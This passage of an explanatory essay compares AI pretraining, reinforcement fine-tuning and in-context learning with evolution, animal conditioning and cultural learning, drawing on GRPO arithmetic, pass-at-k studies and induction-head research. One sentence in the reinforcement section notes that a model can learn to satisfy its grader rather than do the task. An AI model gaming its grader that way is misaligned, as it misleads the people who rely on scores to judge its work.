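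The arithmetic therefore supports only part of Patel's objection. Evolution can't pass on a detailed record of anything, but the bottleneck leaves room for a small amount of knowledge that has stayed useful for a very long time, such as a fear of snakes or a zebra's ability to run. Pretraining has far more room, so the weights also hold football results and the plots of minor novels.

Pretraining also does some of what Patel credited to evolution. Karpathy answered that during pretraining the network picks up facts and, separately, develops general procedures, such as the ability to continue a pattern that is new to it. He thought the facts might be a handicap, and wanted researchers to find ways to remove most of them and keep what he called the "cognitive core".

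Karpathy's evidence for the handicap, in October 2025, came from writing an unusual program of about 8,000 lines. The coding models of the time kept misreading it as a more typical program, apparently because they remembered so many typical ones. By June 2026 he was saying that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The newer models also contain a great deal of knowledge, so the earlier trouble may have had other causes.

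### Engineers in the place of evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had drawn the comparison differently in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the range of abilities that people have.) Byrnes compared the genome to the code that sets up a network and trains it. Training then corresponds to a lifetime of learning, and the trained network to an adult. Evolution corresponds to the process that produced the code, and engineers do most of that work.

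The sizes fit this alignment better than Karpathy's. Nanochat, the program that gave Karpathy so much trouble, contains every step needed to build a simple chatbot. If its lines average 50 characters, it is less than half a megabyte, though it relies on much larger software libraries. In both cases, a short recipe starts a process that produces something far larger.

Karpathy has also, in effect, measured how much this outer process has achieved. He rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, and trained it on the original data using methods from 33 years later. The error fell by half, but to reduce it further he had to add data and train for longer. Three decades of researchers trying designs and keeping the good ones had produced a learner that got more from the same experience, which is what Patel thought evolution does.

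On the other hand, the code contains almost nothing like a fear of snakes. A network has to learn from its data even what an animal inherits, which may be part of the reason it needs so much data. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), or very roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for 20 years would encounter 365 million words, about 1/30,000 as many.

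Pretraining also stops, whereas people keep learning throughout their lives, a difference Byrnes himself emphasised. When a person works on a hard problem, what they learn in the first five minutes changes how they think in the next five. Byrnes expected AGI to learn continually in the same way. He pointed out that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, didn't do this because its weights stayed fixed while it was in use. He conceded that GPT-3 could be called a learning algorithm of a sort, since its early layers pick things up from the input and its later layers apply them. Nobody designed that algorithm; gradient descent found it. So even on Byrnes's account, pretraining resembles evolution in one respect, because a slow process of improvement produced a faster one inside the system it was improving.

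### Learning rules that nobody wrote

Byrnes doubted that an automated search would ever take over the engineers' part. People had invented every familiar learning algorithm, he wrote, because automated search is suited to finding things that are very complicated but quick to test, and learning algorithms are neither. An image classifier has to capture what trucks look like from every angle, and a computer can run it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles but can take weeks on a supercomputer to try out once.

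*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) had already described one exception, a search that produced an entire rule for learning from reward, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Byrnes allowed for such cases but thought it significant that none had matched the results of the best human designs.

In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained many artificial agents on video games and other simulated tasks, using a learning rule that was itself a neural network. An outer loop adjusted this network so that agents trained with it did better. The resulting rule outperformed the leading hand-written ones on a standard set of Atari games, and also did well on games not used in the search. The researchers suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement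 learning algorithms.

This has the structure Byrnes said a true counterpart of evolution would need, with a slow outer search designing the learner and a fast inner process doing the learning. But the outer search of Oh and colleagues used gradients, so it was no more a process of selection than pretraining is. Selection did produce Lion, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) cites Lion as an example of symbolic evolution, in which a program repeatedly alters short pieces of code and keeps the versions that work best. The same paper describes a third method, asking a language model to suggest improvements to an algorithm over many rounds.

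Byrnes's point about expense still has some force, because running agents through a lifetime in a video game costs far less than pretraining a large language model. His prediction that people would keep designing the learning rules looks much less certain than it did in 2021. The comparison between pretraining and a lifetime doesn't depend on who designs the rules, though. If an automated search finds them, the search takes the place of evolution, and pretraining is still the lifetime.

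### Breeding networks for what they can learn

Researchers can also run selection and gradient descent together to see what each contributes. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, started with a population of networks and trained each one briefly. The networks that scored best after training became parents, but their offspring received the weights the parents had before training, with random noise added. Selection could therefore favour good starting weights, but nothing a parent had learned passed to the next generation.

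On one task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, combining gradient descent with selection appeared to fail completely. After 2,000 generations, the networks kept the pole up for about five time steps, no better than untrained networks. Gradient descent alone and selection alone each produced networks that kept it up for the maximum of 1,000.

In a second task, the networks had to learn which attributes go with which items, such as various plants, birds and fish. The combined procedure again seemed to achieve nothing over 4,000 generations, but selection had made the networks fast learners without teaching them the task. When Midler and Pan Vazquez then trained them normally, they reached the required standard after 148 passes through the data, whereas networks with random starting weights needed 1,597.

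That is close to Patel's picture of evolution, which supplies an ability to learn, while the knowledge comes later. Pretraining is different, because a pretrained model can already do many things and can also learn new ones quickly.

The public reviews in *eLife*, which published the study, give reasons for caution. One reviewer found it implausible as a model of evolution that offspring should inherit a complete set of weights, which the genomic bottleneck rules out. The same reviewer asked for a comparison without selection, in which a network trains a little, receives some noise and trains again, because without it nobody can tell how much selection contributes. Evolution also prepares animals for many tasks, whereas the procedure used only one at a time. The other reviewer considered the algorithm a rediscovery of methods that machine learning researchers already had, and guessed that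 selection might have sped up learning merely by pushing the network's responses to all the items far apart, which would turn a structured problem into an easy one of attaching labels.

If that guess is right, the networks had not become better learners in general. Evidence of general improvement would have to come from tasks the population had never encountered, as it did for the rule Oh and colleagues found.

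### A learner that begins with a library

Both comparisons largely ignore what is in the data. Predators, weather and food affect which members of an evolving population survive, and a young animal learns from what happens to it. A language model in pretraining learns only from what people have written. In the example of the poisonous berry, it gets a written warning that the red ones are dangerous, without ever eating one or seeing a beetle die. Dennett put this kind of warning at the very top of his tower.

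Writers have usually selected what to keep before a model sees their text. A textbook contains the proof that worked and leaves out the failed attempts. Copying did well in the tournament of learning strategies for much the same reason. Text is a less reliable guide than the behaviour copied there, since people also write down rumours and lies, and pretraining rewards a correct prediction of the next word whether or not the sentence is true.

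The best-known version of the cultural answer is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that many others have gathered, and that it is a mistake to think of the models mainly as intelligent agents. A market price, for example, condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model condenses a huge body of text into something that can answer questions.

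In Dennett's terms, this makes the model a pair of scissors and the user the Gregorian creature who picks them up. The comparison works well when someone asks a model to explain a tax form, but less well when the model carries out a long task by itself, choosing each step based on how the last one turned out. The cultural answer is strongest for pretraining alone, before reward has shaped what the model does.

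It also explains a weakness of models that learn only from text. Rogers's copiers did well only while enough other animals kept checking the environment, and these models depend on people in the same way. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, makes a similar complaint in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He says that language models first gained enormously by absorbing the internet, but that the internet is finite and the world is vastly bigger than anything stored there.

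### Is imitation a basic kind of learning?

Sutton had gone further in September 2025, when Patel interviewed him for *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that language models learn what a person did in a given situation, with the implication that they should do the same, and that no animal learns this way. According to Sutton, psychologists know of basic processes for predicting events and for controlling them by trial and error, but none for imitation. He pointed out that babies wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone showing them the correct movements, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

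Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live on seals in the Arctic, people have to find them, kill them and prepare the meat safely, which takes many steps that no individual could work out by reasoning. Each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton agreed but saw copying as a small addition to trial and error and prediction. He thought that someone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

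Heyes's view that babies have to learn to imitate gives Sutton some support. But even if imitation isn't a basic process, it could still account for most of what people can do and squirrels can't.

A more serious difficulty is that pretraining may not be imitation in Sutton's sense. When Patel suggested that predicting the next word was a goal, Sutton answered that it couldn't be one, because the words arrive without the model having any influence over them. A dog that hears a bell and expects food has no influence over the food either. By this description, pretraining belongs with classical conditioning, which is prediction learning and so is on Sutton's list of basic processes. Like simple conditioning, pretraining is also instructive rather than selective.

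A dog's expectations are separate from its actions, however, whereas a language model's predictions become its actions. During pretraining the model predicts the next word, and once people start using it, it says the words it predicts. Sutton's objection applies to this second stage. The model has learned which words usually follow, but pretraining never shows it the consequences of its *own* words. Karpathy agreed with Sutton that animals don't learn from direct examples of the correct action, and the nearest case he could think of was an adult guiding a child's hand to show how a spoon works.

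Sutton also worried that starting from human knowledge might hold a system back later. This worry comes from his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that can use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods that depend on what people already know. In Go, for example, AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and its successor AlphaZero beat it without having seen any. Karpathy doubted that this carries over, because Go is a small closed world in which even a beginner's random moves lead to a win or a loss. Random actions in most of life produce no such result, as he had found with his web agent.

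In the later Sequoia interview, Sutton says that prior knowledge is fine in principle but tends to cause trouble in practice, when researchers become attached to it. His main complaint there is that a model's weights never change once people are using it. He and Karpathy therefore disagree less than the first interview suggested, because both accept that a learner may start with knowledge and want it to keep learning from experience.

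### Neither one level nor halfway between two

Other researchers don't match pretraining to a single level. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that he didn't think pretraining had a human counterpart. He said it is meant to do the work of both evolution and a person's early years. He added that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows less, but understands what they know more deeply.

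Sutskever thought evolution might have an advantage over pretraining in some respects. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had removed his emotions. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Evolution seems to have given people a built-in sense of how well things are going, and Sutskever wasn't sure a model could get this from text.

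He also offered a way to tell inherited knowledge from good learning. Hundreds of millions of years of selection could explain why people see and move extremely well, but people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which their ancestors never needed. He took this as a sign that people have a better method of learning, one that doesn't depend on a complicated stock of inherited knowledge. Evolution is still part of the explanation, since that method presumably evolved too. The argument supports Patel's view of what evolution mainly supplies.

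In *Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that pretraining lies between evolution and human learning. He described a sequence from evolution through long-term and short-term learning to immediate reaction, with the stages of AI training falling between these points. This could explain why pretraining needs trillions of words. A brain starts with its regions already connected to the right inputs and outputs, while a model starts nearly blank and has to make up for the missing evolution.

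That is a reasonable explanation of the appetite for data, but a single line from slow to fast has no place for culture, and pretraining isn't halfway along it in most other ways:

| | Evolution | Learning in one lifetime | Learning from other people | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Earlier genomes | A brain grown from inherited rules | A brain that has already begun to learn | Random weights |
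| Source of the signal | Survival and breeding | Events and their consequences | What others say and do | Human text |
| How change happens | Selection | Conditioning and reward | Copying and reconstruction | Gradient descent |
| What comes out | Rules for growing a brain | One brain, which dies with its owner | Skills and beliefs | Weights that anyone can copy exactly |

Pretraining gives a model a starting point, as evolution does for an animal, but it changes the network roughly as conditioning changes a brain, and its material comes from culture. An argument from any of these analogies therefore depends on which similarity it uses. For example, animals' drives came from the signal that guided evolution, whereas the signal in pretraining is text, so the fact that both processes provide a starting point doesn't imply that a pretrained model will have drives like an animal's. The text does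 describe people who want food, money and revenge, so a model can learn to write as they would. Whether it also comes to pursue anything depends much more on what happens once training rewards its actions.

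## Is reinforcement fine-tuning the same kind of process as learning by reward?

Rewarding a language model for good answers sounds much like rewarding a pigeon for pecking. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) matches the stimuli, responses and reinforcement of behaviourism to the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning, and concludes that the newer field has added computing techniques to behaviourism but no new framework. The terms do correspond, but rewards may still change a model differently from the way they change an animal.

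### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement fine-tuning. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the 16 answers differ. A program then scored them, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution. (It also gave credit for layout, which the example below leaves out.)

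Suppose that 2 of the 16 answers to a question are correct. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean is 0.125. The standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The training method, GRPO, gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage is about +2.65 for a correct answer and −0.38 for a wrong one. The program then works out which change to the weights would make each answer more likely, multiplies that change by the answer's advantage and applies the average over the group. The model becomes more likely to write answers like the two correct ones and less likely to write answers like the other fourteen. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

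Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too, unless such detours are at least as common in the wrong answers. Skinner reported something similar in 1948. He fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of them began repeating a movement, such as turning in circles, that they had apparently been making when the food arrived. Because reward strengthens whatever came before it, a model can also learn to satisfy its grader instead of doing the task.

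A simplified version of the step is mathematically the same as natural selection. In this version, every possible answer has its own probability. Training multiplies each probability by e^(η × advantage), where η is a small step size, and then rescales them to add up to 1. This is the equation from the poisonous berry example, with e^(η × advantage) as an answer's fitness. With η = 0.1, the chance of a correct answer in the example rises from 12.5% to about 16%. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, just as selection can't spread a gene that no animal carries.

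The probabilities of real answers can't be adjusted separately, because the same weights produce all of them. A change that favours one answer also alters the model's answers to questions outside the group, which is why training on some problems can improve performance on others. Reinforcement fine-tuning is therefore a mixture of generate and test and gradient-based learning. The answers exist before the test, and which of them appear doesn't depend on which are correct, as generate and test requires. But the program uses their scores to calculate a gradient instead of keeping any of the answers.

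### When no answer succeeds

If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all 16 are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that, for pass-or-fail scores, the size of the change is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores. With k correct answers in a group of G, that is

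√(k(G − k)) / G

It comes to 0.33 for 2 correct answers out of 16 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half of them are correct.

The model therefore learns very little from hard questions. If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, only about 15% of groups of 16 (1 − 0.99¹⁶) contain any correct answer, and the rest are wasted. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that getting at least one success and one failure takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers, where p is the chance of success. That is about 10 answers when p is 10% and 100 when it is 1%. In a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. A common remedy, described in *DAPO* (2025), is to discard such groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones.

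Skinner had the same difficulty with animals, since an experimenter can't reinforce something an animal never does. His solution was shaping, in which the experimenter first rewards whatever comes closest to the desired behaviour, then gradually demands more. This is how the three crows learned to drop a block through a hole after about 112 trials. A pass-or-fail score gives no credit for coming close, so engineers have to get the same effect by including problems that the model can already sometimes solve.

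### New abilities or more frequent ones?

In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner compared reinforcement to a sculptor working on clay. The finished figure seems entirely new, but each stage differs only slightly from the one before. AI researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement fine-tuning produces anything new even in this sense, or only makes a model do more often what it could already do.

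Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. This shows what a model can do occasionally as well as what it does usually. In one experiment they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

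| Training steps | Solved in one attempt (average) | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training on rewards nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve given many attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model (one with pretraining only) solved 23 and a version trained on rewards solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' successes. Researchers read a base model's answers to the hardest problems it had solved in one set of school mathematics, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer used correct reasoning.

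Several later experiments had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The team then cancelled a longer training run.

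The changes can also be very small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write answers to 120 AIME problems. Wherever its first choice of next word or word fragment differed from the trained model's, they substituted the trained model's choice. They did this at about 4% of positions, and accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced about a third of the improvement.

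### Rare, absent or assembled

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the number of problems solved in 256 attempts usually falls with training, but deny that this shows the model learned nothing new. If a model gets one answer in eight right, it's already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't improve this measure, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives, which can make it fail on other problems. They found that a fair number of problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved.

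They also trained a model using only problems on which all eight of its answers had failed. GRPO would provide no training signal on these problems because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Their method instead scored each failure −1, so it could make the model less likely to repeat those wrong answers. An animal can learn from punishment alone in much the same way. On the harder tests, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

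Part of the dispute is about how rarely a model can solve a problem before it counts as unable to solve it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the problems that Chen and colleagues counted as newly solvable may have been solvable all along. Yue and colleagues point out that a program typing at random would eventually produce any solution, so their claim is about success within a realistic number of attempts.

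The length of training matters too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that 2,000 more steps after progress seemed to have stopped raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The marking was lenient, so better formatting can't explain all of the gain. ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training, found that models kept learning to solve new problems in some difficult areas and levelled off in others, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). The run cancelled in *What Broke & Why* might have shown the same.

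The strongest evidence that reinforcement fine-tuning can produce something new comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew everything the model had seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an invented game of rewriting strings of letters. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", then "bae" can become "bc" and then "a". During pretraining, the model saw only single steps like these. The researchers then limited the length of its output and rewarded it for reaching the right final letter. Some problems were too long to solve one step at a time within that limit.

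On the two hardest groups of problems, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement fine-tuning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", and reused them. These became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a short run would have missed them. Without the artificial limit on length, the base model might have reached some of the answers step by step, but pretraining contained no examples of the shortcuts.

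The result also held for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights that simplified logic circuits. It had learned from demonstrations to remove one component at a time. Before training on rewards, it rarely solved any of the 160 circuits that were too long for this method, even in 1,024 attempts. After that training, it solved 57 of them within 16 attempts.

Improvements in single steps can have this effect. Suppose that a problem takes 12 steps and a model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 60,000 attempts, so it will almost always fail even if given 1,024 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises each step to 90%, the model will solve the long one 28% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that new abilities arise from strengthening steps the model could already perform. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM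 Agents?* (2026) found that training on rewards let an agent solve more problems that required several searches, each depending on the last. The training made no difference on pure reasoning problems. The paper still attributes the gain to changing how often the model uses strategies it already had.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether a new combination of old steps counts as a new ability. We would normally say that a pigeon trained to turn in a circle has learned a new ability, even though it could already move its feet. By that standard, reinforcement fine-tuning can create new abilities, though short runs on ordinary mathematics problems probably do little more than make existing solutions more frequent.

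### How much a score can teach

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the chance of passing is p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0.54 bits when p is 12.5%, as in the group with two correct answers, and only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. By comparison, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the information in pretraining text at roughly 3 bits per token.

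R1-Zero wrote 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in all. Their correctness scores supplied at most 5.3 million bits, about as much as pretraining gets from a dozen novels. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of such training puzzling, since a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it gets one score.

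Pretraining probably explains most of this. A few bits can have a large effect when they only have to select among abilities a model already has, because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one item out of a million. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation, since a small number of different choices produced most of the improvement. The scores could never have taught R1-Zero English or algebra. They also don't limit how elaborate a solution can be, because the model generates the steps and the score only confirms the result.

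A food pellet is no more informative than a test score, but rats can also learn without pellets. Rats that found no food in Tolman's maze for ten days still learned their way through it during that time. R1-Zero's weights, by contrast, changed only in response to scores during reinforcement fine-tuning.

### Imitating good answers

Supervised fine-tuning is easy to confuse with reinforcement fine-tuning. It trains a model on examples of good answers written by people or other models, using the same procedure as pretraining. The model doesn't try out answers of its own, so it learns by imitation rather than by reward.

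DeepSeek left this stage out for R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. So for R1, the finished product, DeepSeek trained first on thousands of example conversations, then with rewards, then on selected answers from the model as further examples, and finally with rewards again.

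Training a model on its own successful answers combines the two methods. The model makes attempts, a program discards the failures, and the model learns to imitate the rest. This is closer to literal generate and test than GRPO is, but it did worse in the letter-rewriting game, where it improved faster at first and then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the model copied everything in a successful answer, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also used the failures, so it could weaken steps that appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Evolution strategies benefit from low-scoring variants in a similar way.

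One clear advantage of imitation is that it can teach a model things it would never have tried. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model trained on answers written by R1 solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. But the benefit depends on the examples. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, imitation reduced what the agent could solve on the same multi-search problems where rewards had increased it.

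### Five hundred trials at once

Animals also learn by reward under very different conditions from R1-Zero, which produced 512 answers before each change to its weights and could try every question 16 times from the same state. A rat can't approach the same fork in a maze 16 times without remembering the earlier visits, and it can't pool its experience directly with that of other rats. The training program also calculates a separate change for every weight in the network, and nobody has shown that a brain does this for all its connections.

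The trials come from a model already trained on a huge amount of text. This solves the cold start problem, but Yue and colleagues suggest it may also keep the model from producing very unusual answers.

In his podcast interview with Patel, Karpathy said that people use reinforcement learning mostly for physical skills such as throwing, and hardly at all for solving problems. If he is right, reinforcement fine-tuning takes a method that animals use for movement and applies it to tasks that people handle in some other way.

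A pigeon will eventually stop pecking a lever that no longer delivers food. But a model's weights don't change after training ends, so from then on it can learn from its failures only in context.

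## Do in-context learning and reasoning move the trials inside the model?

Adapting to new material and testing options before acting are separate abilities. Pavlov's dogs adapted to the bell without comparing alternatives, and a chess program can compare thousands of moves without learning from the game. In-context adaptation alone is therefore not enough to put a model on the Popperian floor of Dennett's tower, where the earlier comparison with AI training placed in-context learning.

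In-context learning and reasoning matter more than they used to. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), work on language models long focused on learning during training, but learning while the model is in use now has a growing role.

### A loop inside the loop

In-context learning became widely known through OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, then a new case to complete, without changing any of its 175 billion weights. They described pretraining as an outer loop in which the model develops a broad set of skills, and in-context learning as an inner loop in which it uses those skills to adapt to a task or simply recognise it.

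Brown and colleagues deliberately used the term "in-context learning" for two quite different processes, adapting to new information in the input and recognising something already learned. On a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with many. The examples were about other facts, so they presumably helped the model use what it already knew, perhaps by showing what kind of answer to give. GPT-3 could also use a made-up word after seeing one definition, and in that case it had to get the meaning from the input.

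The nesting can go one level deeper. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) gave GPT-3 several learning tasks one after another in the same input. The model learned the later tasks better than the first, apparently because the earlier ones had changed its expectations about such tasks.

### How a fixed network can learn

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which attention blocks alternate with blocks that process each position in the text separately. An attention block computes a key and a value for every earlier token. It compares the keys with a query from the current position and adds up the values, and those whose keys match the query count for more in the sum. The keys, values and queries are activations, temporary numbers that depend on the text, whereas the model's weights stay the same.

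von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that this process can do the same thing as training. Suppose that the input contains N examples, each pairing a number xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, and that the answer is always some fixed multiple of the number. A learner that starts with a multiple of zero and takes one step of gradient descent, with step size η, will predict for a new number x:

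prediction = (η / N) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x)

An attention block can compute this sum directly, with the xᵢ as keys, the yᵢ as values and x as the query. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new number is 3 and η is 0.4, the result is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6, which is correct. The model gives the same output as a trained learner would, without any change to its weights.

When the researchers trained a single attention layer on many problems of this kind, its predictions matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly. Networks with more layers learned a version that outperformed plain gradient descent. But the layers were simpler than those in real language models, and the researchers expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

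It is still uncertain whether large models do this. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, found that showing a model examples affected its behaviour in much the same way as fine-tuning it on them. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the supporting experiments had used networks trained specifically to learn in context, or weights set by hand that don't resemble those of real models. When they tested LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights trained on ordinary text, they found that examples in the prompt changed its outputs in different ways from gradient descent.

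*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed induction heads as a mechanism for in-context learning. These are small units within attention blocks that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Dr Quillfeather", an induction head makes "Quillfeather" more likely the next time "Dr" appears. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which disabling these heads made in-context learning considerably worse. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified network, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length.

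Copying can't explain how a model works out that it should give the opposite of each word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied function-vector heads, a largely separate set of units that carry a compact representation of the task to the position where the model produces its answer. They disabled each set in turn and found that larger models depend mainly on function-vector heads to learn from examples. *When Context Sticks* (2026) notes their suggestion that induction heads may be a stepping stone to function-vector heads during training.

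*Context Collapse* (2026) lists Bayesian inference beside gradient descent as another account of in-context learning. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% chance to the task "give the opposite", and each example is ten times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. After three examples, the chance is about 91%. The calculation uses the same equation as the spread of cautious animals in the poisonous berry example, with the probability of the examples in place of fitness.

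The accounts differ on whether in-context learning is trial and error. In the Bayesian account it resembles selection, although pretraining supplied all the candidates. In the gradient account it is instruction rather than selection, because the examples directly determine the change. The work on function-vector heads seems more consistent with a model recognizing a familiar task than with it fitting a new rule, but a large model could easily do both.

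### Weights or context?

An animal can inherit a response or adjust to its surroundings, and the better option depends on how stable the world is and how reliable experience is. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested whether the same factors determine what a transformer stores in its weights and what it takes from context. They compared learning in context to plasticity, the ability of one set of genes to produce different results in different conditions. For example, a water flea that detects chemicals from a predator grows a protective helmet, while a genetically identical flea in safe water doesn't.

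Researchers trained small transformers on two tasks. In one, the network saw ten points on a wave and had to predict another point. In the other, it saw two handwritten characters, each labelled 0 or 1, and had to label a new image of one of them. It could copy the label from the matching example or memorise the labels of all 1,623 characters. The researchers varied how much the correct wave or labels changed during training. They also varied the noise in the points and the accuracy of the example labels.

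After 50,000 training steps, they showed each network examples that conflicted with its recent training and calculated a score:

preference for context = error against weights / (error against weights + error against context)

If a network's answer is 0.9 away from what its training implies and 0.1 away from what the examples imply, it scores 0.9, so it is relying mostly on context.

The networks tended to rely on what they had stored in their weights when the task stayed the same during training. When the task kept changing but the examples were reliable, they relied on context. The exception was the character task with perfectly accurate labels, where they relied on context even if the labels never changed.

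The exception makes sense under the inequality for animal learning, rb − c > sb. If context is always right (r = 1) and using it has no cost (c = 0), learning is never worse than a fixed response, and in a completely stable world the two are equally good. Ku and colleagues argue that networks then favour whichever method is easier to acquire. Copying a label takes one simple circuit, but memorising 1,623 labels takes a lot of training. When the researchers reduced the number of characters to 100, with stable and mostly accurate labels, the networks relied on their weights first and switched to context later.

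With the full set of characters and unchanging labels, networks could also start by relying on context and gradually store the labels in their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this to an experiment by the biologist Conrad Waddington, who exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which gave some of them unusual wing veins. He bred only from those flies and eventually produced flies that developed these veins without heat.

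The likeness is functional, as the researchers say. Waddington's flies changed through selection, while the networks changed through gradient descent. The networks were also tiny, with four layers. Still, the division is easy to recognise in large language models, which have English grammar in their weights but must get the names of a user's files from the input.

### Only a difference of speed?

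*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats training and in-context learning as one process running at different speeds. It ranks the parts of a system by how often each is updated. In an ordinary transformer, the attention blocks respond to every token and are assigned an infinite update frequency. The other blocks, which hold the long-term knowledge from pretraining, have a frequency of zero once training is over. On this view, pretraining is also in-context learning, with the entire training set as the context.

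Their clearest case is linear attention, a simplified form that keeps its memory of the text in a single table of numbers:

new memory = old memory + value × key

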